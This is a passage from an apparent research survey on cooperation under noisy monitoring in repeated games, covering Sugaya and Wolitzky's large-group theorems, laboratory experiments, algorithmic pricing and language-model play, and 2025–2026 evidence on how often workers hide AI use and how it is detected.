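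These figures are ceilings, and real equilibria may fall well short of them. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a partial converse: if there are separate public signals about each player, and none of the signals is extremely rare, the players can reach almost any mutually beneficial outcome once detectability is much larger than the discount rate. In a version of the same prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least twice the discount rate, but the proof guarantees that payoff only when detectability is about 340 times the discount rate.

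The ceiling holds no matter who sees the signals. To prove this, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagined a neutral mediator who receives every signal and privately tells each player what to do, while the players see none of the signals. This arrangement can produce every outcome that any other way of sharing the same signals can, so a ceiling that holds for it also holds for cartels that withhold information from their members, as some of those described earlier did.

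The effect of group size on detectability depends on what the monitor publishes. Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of flagging an actor who restrains and a 50% chance of flagging one who defects, independently across actors. If the monitor publishes names, the detectability of a defection is 11.8 however many actors there are. If it publishes only the total number of flags, detectability is 11.8 divided by the number of actors, or about 0.12 with a hundred actors and 0.012 with a thousand.

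### One bit for a thousand players

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, turn this into a general rule about how much information a group needs. They begin with a case in which it needs very little. Any number of players face a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round they all learn only whether anyone defected. If everyone else cooperates, one player's choice determines the signal. A thousand players therefore need no more patience than ten, even though they share only one bit of information.

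Suppose that each player who intends to show restraint defects by accident 1% of the time. One player's choice affects the signal only if nobody else defects. The chance of that is 91% in a group of ten and 37% in a group of a hundred, but less than one in 20,000 in a group of a thousand. In a group that large, there is an alarm in almost every round, whatever any one player does. The group could use its single bit differently, such as to report whether more than 15 people defected, but the limit on pivotal players applies to any such rule.

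Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how informative a signal is by its channel capacity, a concept from information theory. They define the channel capacity, C, as the most information the signal can carry per round about what all the players actually did, including their slips. A signal with two possible values can carry at most one bit, and a signal with 1,024 values at most ten. Errors in the signal reduce the amount further.

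When players sometimes defect by accident, the incentives a signal can create are tied to its capacity to carry information. A signal that responds strongly to a player's deliberate defections must also respond to accidental ones, because the two are indistinguishable. It therefore carries information about that player in every round, even when everyone intends to restrain. Without accidental defections, the single bit could deter the whole group while carrying no information as long as everyone restrained.

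If players slip independently, the information a signal carries about each player sums to at most the information it carries about the whole group. A signal with capacity C can therefore carry at most C/N per player on average, and it may carry less. For example, if two players each slip half the time, a report on whether exactly one of them slipped provides one bit about the pair but nothing about either player alone.

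Combining these two steps with the 2023 limit gives the main result. Cooperation is impossible when

**(1 − delta) × N/C is large.**

"Impossible" means that the immediate gain players give up through restraint, averaged over players and rounds, is close to zero. If the discount factor delta stays fixed, sustaining restraint requires the number of bits of information to grow in proportion to the number of players, N. If the information stays fixed, the discount rate must fall in proportion to 1/N.

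For groups of moderate size, the exact bound is far from ruling out full restraint. With a one-bit signal, a delta of 0.9, slips in 10% of actions, payoffs that range over 2 units and an average gain of 0.5 from defecting, it excludes full restraint only in groups of more than about 12,800. Smaller groups may fail too, and the rule for collective punishment below gives much lower thresholds, but the general theorem does not prove that they fail. It does establish how the information required grows with group size.

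Many signals have a capacity that does not grow with the group, such as the price in Green and Porter's market, the level of a shared fish stock or the output of a team. A price can take infinitely many values, but random shocks blur it, so it carries limited information. By contrast, ratings on eBay or Airbnb provide separate evidence about each seller or host, so their capacity grows in proportion to the number of people rated. Capacity also grows with the group under random matching, where everyone sees their own partner's action. In these cases C/N stays roughly constant, and a large group need not fail for lack of information, although the information may be scattered among people who can't easily combine it.

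The theorem concerns the average player, so a large group can do well with little information if few of its members are tempted to deviate. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a seller chooses between high and low quality, and many buyers choose whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to deviate, since buyers gain from buying a good product, and one bit of information about quality is enough to discipline the seller for any number of buyers.

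Slips must also be independent. If they are independent between groups of K players but not within them, the bound is the same as if the signal's capacity were K times as large. If a single shock can affect everyone, K equals N and the bound no longer depends on the number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether some version of their result holds under weaker assumptions about noise.

### Checking a few at random

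A group with little information can still use it well by checking a few members at random and publishing what it finds. Suppose each member faces an independent chance of an audit in every round, equal to C/N. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient members can then sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome as long as

**(1 − delta) × N × log N/C is small.**

This condition is the reverse of the impossibility condition except for a factor of log N, which is about 7 for a thousand members and 14 for a million. With a thousand members and ten audits a round, each member is audited on average about once every hundred rounds. Restraint fails if members care only about a period much shorter than that, and the theorem guarantees restraint if they care about a period much longer than about 700 rounds. The theorem gives no exact threshold.

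The extra factor comes from the way the proof handles bad luck. It divides play into long blocks and gives each member an account that rises and falls with their own audit results. At the end of a block, the group settles the accounts by adjusting each member's treatment in the next one. Occasionally an account gets too high or too low to settle, and the whole plan for the current block has to change. This is very unlikely for any one member, but in a group of a thousand it is much more likely to happen to someone. Longer blocks make it rarer, but members must be more patient to wait for them to end.

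Each member's account should also depend only on evidence about that member. Otherwise, one member might misbehave to push another's account past its threshold. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether their theorem holds when evidence about different members is mixed. The theorem also assumes that the gain from defecting stays bounded as the group grows. If one firm can take an entire market by undercutting the others, and the market grows with the number of firms, that gain grows too.

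### Punishing everyone or only the suspect

Suppose the same monitor, with its 2% false alarm rate and 50% alarm rate for each actor, is used on a group where a single flag on anyone can trigger punishment for everyone, and let g be 0.5. The formula for the best payoff with a shared good-or-bad signal, V = 1 − g/(L − 1), then applies with the false alarm rate and likelihood ratio for the whole group.

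| Actors | Chance of a false alarm per round | Likelihood ratio (L) | Best payoff, everyone punished | Best payoff, only the flagged actor punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 12.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 18% | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 45% | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 34 or more | 50% or more | Below 1.5 | 0 | 0.98 |

With the monitor and the temptation unchanged, a group of 34 actors has a false alarm in half of all rounds. A defection raises the chance of an alarm to 74%, which is less than 1.5 times as high, so mistaken punishments cancel the entire gain from restraint.

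The last column assumes that the group can punish the flagged actor without hurting anyone else. Each actor then faces a false alarm rate of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 25, whatever the group's size. If the punishment is a fine that goes to the other actors, the remaining loss of 0.02 disappears, as it did for the business partners with the complaints register. If the others lose a valuable partner when they exclude someone, the payoff is lower.

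A group of 34 could still use collective punishment if it tolerated a few flags before reacting. With a hundred actors, two false flags per round are normal, so six are much better evidence that something is wrong. But any strict threshold requires patience, because a defection seldom raises the count from five flags to six. The next table shows how much patience a group needs to keep at least half of the gains from restraint when enough flags in one round end cooperation for good. Patience is measured as 1/(1 − delta), which can be read as the expected number of rounds.

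| Actors | Flags that end cooperation | Smallest 1/(1 − delta) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 6 | 58 |
| 200 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 30 | 6 million |
| 1,000 | 61 | 17 trillion |

If a round lasts a week, 500 actors would have to look ahead more than 100,000 years. If the group punishes only the flagged actor, they would have to look ahead about two rounds, whatever the size of the group.

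Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in general, collective punishment under independent noise sustains cooperation only if 1/(1 − delta) is roughly exponential in N. Their result covers all equilibria in which the players' prospects move together in fixed proportions, so that bad news for one is bad news for all. It also covers equilibria in which players form two opposed camps and one camp gains whenever the other loses.

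To sustain restraint, the punishment multiplied by one player's effect on its probability must exceed the gain from defecting. But the punishment multiplied by its overall probability cannot exceed what the group has to lose. One player's effect must therefore be a reasonable fraction of the overall probability. In a large group, this holds only for events so extreme that they almost never happen, and their probability falls exponentially as the group grows.

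Better evidence does not help, because the best collective scheme has only two responses, to carry on or to punish everybody, and so needs just one bit of information even if the group sees exactly what every player did. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result about firms that react too quickly has a similar cause, since very short rounds also make one defection small compared with the noise.

The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, because each knows that failing to do his part will mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could never manage it. Sugaya and Wolitzky agree that this threat would not work in a group that large, but note that large groups often cooperate by other means.

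One of their examples is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel whose more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors each producer's sales. It can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, and the producer may also face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of the farm. Nothing suggests that producers keep to their quotas because they fear a general price war. The case fits the theory, in which targeted punishment is preferable, but the federation can rely on the law, whereas players in a repeated game must enforce their agreement themselves. The farmers, fishers and herders whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied are closer to the model. They managed shared resources by watching individuals and punishing those who broke the rules, often without outside enforcement.

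Sugaya and Wolitzky offer these cases as illustrations and call for more systematic tests. Large groups that tried to rely on collective threats may have collapsed before anybody could study them, so the survivors can't show how often each method fails.

Targeting also has limits. Rewards alone cannot sustain contributions to the large public goods described earlier, in which some people never contribute, but Sugaya and Wolitzky found that contributions become possible again if the group can penalize people who refuse to contribute. A large group may therefore need both to identify who defected and to be able to make a member worse off against that member's will, as the maple syrup federation can.

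## Experiments, 2009 to 2026: people and learning algorithms under noisy monitoring

Economists have tested these models on people in laboratories, where they can vary the signal without changing the rest of the game. Subjects play for money through computers, and the chance of another round serves as delta. When a game ends, each subject gets a new partner, so people play several repeated games and can learn from earlier ones.

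### Noisier prices

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, built a simple laboratory version of Green and Porter's market. Pairs drawn from 240 students at Ohio State University chose low or high output, then both saw the same number, representing the market price. Random noise moved this number around an average of 20 if both chose low output, 18 if one chose high and 16 if both did. Delta was 0.9 and g was 1/3. Subjects learned their earnings only at the end of each game, so earnings could not reveal a partner's choices during play.

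With the noise Aoyagi and Fréchette used, a low price is at most e^(2/β) times as likely after one defection as after mutual restraint, where β is the standard deviation of the noise divided by √2. Using this maximum as the likelihood ratio L in the earlier formula, V = 1 − g/(L − 1), reproduces their theoretical payoffs. Restraint can be an equilibrium only if L exceeds 1 + g, which is 1.33 here. Payoffs in the table are scaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual restraint gives 1, and the last column leaves out the early games.

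| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest L | Best symmetric equilibrium payoff | Average payoff in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs fell with every increase in noise, but less steeply than the theory predicts. Subjects with clear signals earned less than the best equilibrium allows, and subjects with poor signals earned more. People also show restraint for reasons that the theory leaves out. In a control condition where partners changed after every round, the average payoff was still 0.42. Subjects under the heaviest noise earned 0.47, which was not significantly higher, so facing the same partner repeatedly gave them no measurable gain.

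Behavior in the opening round reflects the theoretical threshold more clearly. By the last game, 85% of subjects opened with restraint in the three conditions where it could be an equilibrium, compared with 41% where it could not. Payoffs were almost identical across conditions at first but had diverged by the third game, which suggests that subjects learned from experience whether their signals could support restraint.

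Their punishments were simpler than those in the theory. In most conditions, the best-fitting rule was to restrain if the latest price was above a cut-off and defect if it was below. A high price therefore ended a punishment, whereas in the best schemes that Abreu and colleagues found, a sufficiently low price ends it.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested whether quick reactions help firms collude. Subjects chose outputs and saw noisy prices, and some had to wait longer than others before changing output. Quick reactions should help firms that see each other clearly, but in the experiment this advantage disappeared when prices were noisy. This partly agrees with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's impossibility result.

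### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Noise can also change what people do, rather than what they see. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), a computer reversed some of the subjects' choices at random. Subjects knew when it had reversed their own choice, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A subject who showed restraint gave up 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8. Delta was 7/8, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. The table covers the last four games that each of the 384 subjects played.

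| Benefit to partner divided by cost | g | Choices reversed | Subjects | Restraint in first round | Restraint in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 72 | 54% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 8 | 52 | 75% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 1 in 8 | 64 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 in 8 | 90 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 in 16 | 58 | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.33 | None | 48 | 83% | 78% |

In the first row's game, the grim trigger would sustain restraint if there were no errors, since it needs a delta of only 2/3. But when one choice in eight is reversed, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. Subjects showed much less restraint in this game than in the others, where restraint could be an equilibrium.

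In the game with the largest benefit, reversing one choice in 16 did no measurable harm. Subjects adapted by tolerating a first defection. When both players had cooperated until one of them defected, the other cooperated again 42% of the time without errors, 77% when one choice in 16 was reversed, and 66% when one in eight was. Many subjects said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

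This leniency makes statistical sense. With one choice in eight reversed, a single defection is seven times as likely from someone who meant to defect as from someone who meant to restrain, and two in a row are 49 times as likely. A player who waits for a second defection acts on much stronger evidence, as does a cartel that sets a lower trigger price.

But leniency can be exploited. One of the most common rules was tit-for-two-tats, which answers two consecutive defections with one. It is not an equilibrium in any of these games, because a partner who alternates between defection and restraint would seldom be punished. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for subjects who did this and found no significant number. A harsher rule, which abandons restraint for good after two consecutive rounds containing a defection, is an equilibrium when the benefit is four times the cost, but only if there are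 errors. Without errors, a player could defect once at the start and go unpunished.

When one choice in eight was reversed in that game, about 23% of subjects seem to have always defected, although cooperative strategies earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that subjects had not fully learned how others played, and so were not in equilibrium. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which reproduced the main finding in 2016.

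### Does private evidence reduce restraint?

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared all three types of monitoring in one game. Delta was 0.9, g and l were both 0.36, and signals were wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw the signals about both of them. Under private monitoring, each saw only the signal about the other. Under perfect monitoring, each saw the other's true actions, but a lottery made earnings vary as much as in the other two groups. The restraint rates come from the last four games on which the three groups could be compared.

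| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Restraint in first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Restraint in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Restraint after restraining and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Restraint after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Private monitoring did not lower restraint compared with perfect monitoring. Restraint was 12 percentage points lower under private monitoring than with public signals, but the difference was statistically significant in the first round and not over all rounds. Each condition had only four sessions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

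After the first round, these subjects matched their partner's action about 12 percentage points more often than they would have if they had chosen independently, even though they had no shared record.

They did not do it by playing the equilibria in the theory. The belief-free strategies described earlier would give patient players about 0.96 in this game, but subjects earned about 0.46, which is also their share of restraint because g and l are equal. Subjects with perfect monitoring earned no more, so private signals can't be the main reason for the shortfall. In both groups, more than a quarter of subjects seem to have defected in every round, and more accurate signals alone would not make them show restraint.

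Under private monitoring, the most common strategy other than permanent defection was to keep a running tally of good and bad signals and cooperate as long as the tally was not negative. About a fifth of subjects seem to have used this strategy, compared with none under perfect monitoring. The tally is a crude version of the long reviews in Matsushima's proof. Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage done by noise.

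Restraint was statistically significantly higher with public signals than with perfect monitoring, and the reason for this is less clear. Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment with noisy prices had found the reverse. The advantage may depend on the kind of signal, because two numbers, one about each player, show who seems to have defected, while a single price does not.

*Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later experiment with several sets of payoffs, found more cooperation with public signals than with private ones only when restraint was costly relative to its benefit. In Aoyagi and colleagues' game, the benefit to the partner was 3.8 times the cost, so their result does not rule out that shared evidence matters when the temptation to defect is strong.

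### Punishing less when evidence is weak

If bad signals say little about what the other player did, each one has to trigger a stronger response to deter defection. Suppose that g = l and signals are right with probability a. A player is more likely to restrain after a good signal than after a bad one, by a difference of w. If the partner defects, the partner gains g at once and raises the chance of a bad signal by 2a − 1. A bad signal lowers the player's chance of restraining next time by w, and losing that restraint would cost the partner 1 + g. Defection breaks even when g = delta(2a − 1)w(1 + g), which gives

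**w = g/[delta(2a − 1)(1 + g)].**

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama tested this with 224 students in Tokyo in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (2019). Half the students received signals that were right 90% of the time, and the other half received signals that were right 70% of the time. The researchers set g at 2/9 and the chance of another round at 29/30, so games lasted 30 rounds on average.

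| Signals right | Restraint overall | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Difference | Difference that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.5% | 92.4% | 56.0% | 36.5 points | 23.5 points |
| 70% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 43.7% | 28.9 points | 47.0 points |

Subjects with poor signals should have reacted twice as strongly as those with good ones, but they reacted slightly less strongly. When signals were 90% accurate, a defector gained 0.22 but lost about 0.35 because the other player became less restrained, for a net loss. At 70% accuracy, the gain was the same but the loss was only 0.14, so a selfish player would have done best to always defect.

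Aoyagi and colleagues found a similar pattern. The response to a bad signal needed to be 29 points under perfect monitoring and 37 under private monitoring, but it was 35 and 30 respectively. People seem to treat a doubtful signal as a reason to punish less, whereas the theory requires them to punish more.

In the 70% condition, subjects still showed restraint in about 60% of rounds, although defecting would have earned them more. They may not have noticed this, or they may have had reasons besides money. Such restraint is vulnerable because it lasts only as long as people overlook the gain from defecting or choose not to take it.

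Researchers disagree about how people give the benefit of the doubt in these experiments. They estimate strategies by listing possible rules and finding the mixture that best explains the subjects' choices, so the answer depends on the list. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute most leniency to rules with longer memories, which wait for several bad signals, and still did so after trying some random rules. Kayaba and colleagues included many more rules that react to the latest signal at random, and attribute 60% to 80% of their subjects' play to those. The games also differed, so both groups could be right about their own subjects.

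### Strangers and larger groups

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put 160 subjects into groups of four whose members changed partners at random every round. Delta was 0.95, and g and l were both 1/3. A delta of about 0.44 is enough to deter a first defection in such a group, by the method used earlier for contagion, so the threat of collective collapse should have been more than enough to prevent one.

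One experiment compared four conditions. In the first, people saw only what their current partner did. In the second, they could also pay 5 points to deduct 10 from that partner. In the third, everyone saw a list of all the actions in the group, without names. In the fourth, the list also showed who took each action.

Cooperation was high even in the first condition and rose with experience. Personal punishment increased it significantly, and cooperation was also high when subjects could see names and histories. The list without names did not have this effect. Subjects could see from it that somebody had defected, which was enough to start a collective punishment, but they were reluctant to punish everyone. The average subject instead defected against people who had cheated her personally.

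Camera and Casari found that subjects preferred targeted punishment even in a group of four, where a collective threat would have worked. The experiment is less encouraging about records and reputations, because subjects tended to ignore how a partner had behaved toward others, which is what a label records.

Contagion has supported less cooperation in slightly larger groups. John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 whose members kept changing partners. Aoyagi and colleagues report that subjects could not sustain cooperation in the groups, even where theory allowed it. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that restraint had fallen almost to zero by the end. The payoffs differed from Camera and Casari's, so group size may not fully explain why the two experiments had different results.

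Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) varied group size in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, where subjects could help a partner who changed from round to round. Subjects helped less often in larger groups, although the payoffs and what they could observe stayed the same. When the experimenters introduced worthless tokens, subjects began to exchange them for help, and cooperation no longer fell with group size. A token served as a record that its holder had helped someone, without anyone needing to know whom.

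Even the largest of these groups is far smaller than the groups of thousands in the theory of large groups, so the experiments can't test how much information or patience such groups need. Most subjects were students. Bigoni, Camera and Casari, in *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, found that students cooperated more than clerical workers in the same task, so the rates above may overstate how much other people cooperate. Personal punishment increased cooperation in both groups.

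Experimenters also told subjects how often signals were wrong, how much they could gain by defecting and how likely another round was, which people outside the laboratory rarely know. Parties to a real agreement may disagree about all three, and some will have reason to exaggerate how often innocent conduct looks suspicious. This probably makes restraint harder to sustain than in the laboratory, though real groups can also talk, choose their members and expel people, which most of these experiments ruled out.

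### Algorithms and language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2021) replaced the people with programs that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the profit from each action in each situation and corrects its estimates as it tries different actions. The programs competed in a market model adapted from Green and Porter's. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, but given enough time to learn, they restrained their output.

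A low price set off a price war, whether a rival had overproduced or demand had been weak. The wars began harshly and then faded. They fit Green and Porter's account better than most of the bromine cartel's wars did. The programs needed long training, so the result is limited evidence about real markets, where costs and competitors may change before such programs finish learning.

Language models start a game with habits from their training, so they do not need to learn it from scratch. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player saw the other's actions. After a single defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even if its partner cooperated in every later round. This strategy, called grim trigger, would lower payoffs if signals were noisy. Two players who both used it in Aoyagi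 and colleagues' public-monitoring game would average only 0.37.

GPT-4 became more forgiving when the instructions mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much more capable models have since replaced it, so its particular habits are a poor guide to how agents behave in 2026. But the experiment shows that one sentence of instructions can change how a model punishes, so two copies of the same model may respond quite differently to the same ambiguous signal if their users have described the situation differently.

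## AI delegation in 2025 and 2026: how often it is hidden and what it pays

Applying these models to a norm against AI delegation requires knowing how often people delegate in secret, how likely others are to notice, and how much the delegator gains. Most of the evidence comes from offices and courts, and little of it concerns delegation in the strict sense of handing over a decision. Surveys usually count a worker who has a chatbot tidy an email as using AI, along with a manager who lets one choose whom to promote, though only the manager has delegated in this sense.

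### How many people hide their AI use

The widest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. Deloitte asked British workers similar questions in 2026 and will repeat its survey every six months, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Two other British surveys date from 2025. Booth (2025) reported one, an Ipsos poll for the Guardian, in *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey*. Microsoft commissioned the other, which is reported in *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) studied freelancers and their clients.

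| People asked | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | Had avoided revealing AI use or presented AI content as their own | 57% |
| 25,000 UK workers | May to June 2026 | Use generative AI without their employer's knowledge | 31% |
| The same 25,000 | May to June 2026 | Had used an AI tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
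| Over 1,500 British workers | Published September 2025 | Did not discuss their AI use with their bosses | 33% |
| 2,003 UK employees | October 2025 | Had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| 41 freelancers | Published March 2026 | Disclose AI use only if the client asks | 39% |
| The same 41 | Published March 2026 | Would not disclose it at all | 7% |

The shares differ so much mainly because the questions differed. Microsoft's 71% covers unapproved tools, which workers may use openly in front of colleagues. People who don't discuss AI with their bosses may never have been asked about it, and several of the freelancers thought AI use was so common that it would be awkward to bring it up unprompted.

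Deloitte's 31% comes closest to measuring concealment, but the news reports don't make clear whether it is a share of all workers or only of those who use AI. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports it alongside the finding that 63% of workers have used generative AI for work. If the 31% refers to all workers, about half of those users have used it without their employer's knowledge. If it refers only to users, about a fifth of all workers have done so.

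The 57% in the Melbourne study includes people who had hidden their AI use only rarely. It combines answers to two questions, about avoiding disclosure and about passing off AI content as one's own. On each question, about 40% answered "sometimes" or more often. The answers were anonymous, but some people probably still understated what they had done.

A better measure of delegation in the same study is how many employees relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Two-thirds said they had done so, and 42% said they had done so at least sometimes. Someone who passes on an unchecked answer has let the AI system decide what the answer is, though the task may have been trivial and there may have been no rule that a person had to do it.

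Formal rules do not seem to stop such behaviour. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported using it in ways that contravene policy, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The bans did not necessarily cause the breaches, since employers may ban AI because staff already misuse it, and workers can hardly contravene a policy that does not exist.

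### Why people keep quiet

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, which suggest that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse ratings of their competence and motivation. An earlier presentation of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), compared them with employees who got help from other sources, so the penalty was not just for needing help. It also describes a hiring task with real incentives, in which people who did not use AI themselves were less willing to hire those who did.

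Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Disclosing AI use also made people less trusted in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*. Datbot, a company blog, puts the fall in trust at 18% for investors judging a firm's advertisement and 20% for clients of a graphic designer. According to Schilke and Reimann's abstract, the fall was similar whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

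Trust fell further still when a third party exposed the AI use. Silence is therefore a gamble. If disclosure costs D in lost trust and exposure costs E, silence is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below

**D/E.**

If being found out loses people twice as much trust as disclosing, those who care only about trust will keep quiet unless they think the chance of being found out is at least half. A disclosure requirement changes this only if breaking it carries a separate penalty.

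The size of D seems to depend on what people delegate to AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers. None marked a paper down when its authors disclosed AI assistance, some did when an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when AI had done all the work. Human reviewers may judge differently. Researchers at the University of Kent found that people objected much less to the use of AI for practical tasks, such as coding, than for social tasks meant to show that someone cares.

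The evidence is also narrow. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that the main disclosure experiments used American, Dutch and British samples, and that the effect in advertising was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. In *UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer's push to increase uptake*, Keiichi Nakata of Henley Business School said that people had become more comfortable being open about using AI over the previous year, though some stigma remained.

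### Whether others can tell

The first widely used detectors of AI text were poor. A classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, a likelihood ratio of only 2.9. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of essays by non-native speakers. An overall false alarm rate can therefore hide large differences among writers.

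Detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. Shorter passages are harder to classify because they contain less evidence.

People vary widely in how well they detect AI-written text. Scarfe and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading without telling the markers, who failed to flag 94% of them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to look for AI text, and the majority verdict of five such readers was right for 299 of 300 articles. The Reading result is probably the better guide to everyday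 work, where readers have other things to look for. Much more capable models have since replaced those used in both tests.

Even a perfect text detector would be a poor monitor of delegated decisions. If an official asks a chatbot whether to grant a permit and then writes the letter herself, the letter contains no AI text. If she makes the decision herself and has the chatbot write the letter, the detector flags it even though she followed the norm. The hit rates and false alarm rates above therefore can't serve as r and q for a norm about decisions, and the studies give no way to convert them.

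Employers can also monitor computers and networks. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that Gloucestershire Police dismissed an employee who had used personal accounts to get around blocked AI sites. But Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, told the outlet that employers often lack evidence when staff use chatbots on their own phones, and that it can be unclear whether someone was doing a work task or just learning about a subject.

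Some institutions rely on people to disclose their AI use honestly. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in academic work, often called disclosure an honour system because nobody verifies the statements. Several were unsure what they had to disclose, and one would mention AI use only if it was "substantial". Two people who both intend to follow a disclosure rule may therefore report the same AI use differently. This adds noise that better detectors cannot remove.

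### Discovery through errors

Courts often discover AI use because the AI system has made something up. Opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases cited in a filing, and a lawyer cannot easily explain citing a decision that does not exist. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. A copy from May 2026 listed 1,455 cases. Vaquill (2026) reports that the number had reached 2,184 by 12 October, including 1,492 in the United States. That is about five new entries a day, though some may concern older decisions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing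 themselves.

Britain has far fewer known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's personal statement and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" version. This is closer to delegation than most examples, because the statement is supposed to express what the victim feels.

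These counts are a poor measure of how common AI use is. Charlotin's list includes only cases where AI invented material and someone noticed. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. Almost none of that use will lead to a court decision about fake citations.

A version of Stigler's formula for leaked discounts shows how much this kind of discovery depends on the error rate. Suppose a filing contains n citations, the AI system invents each with probability e, and someone catches an invented citation with probability c. If these events are independent, the chance of discovery is

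**1 − (1 − ec)^n.**

The table assumes 20 citations and a 50% chance of catching each invented one. The error rates are illustrative.

| Share of citations that are invented | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% |

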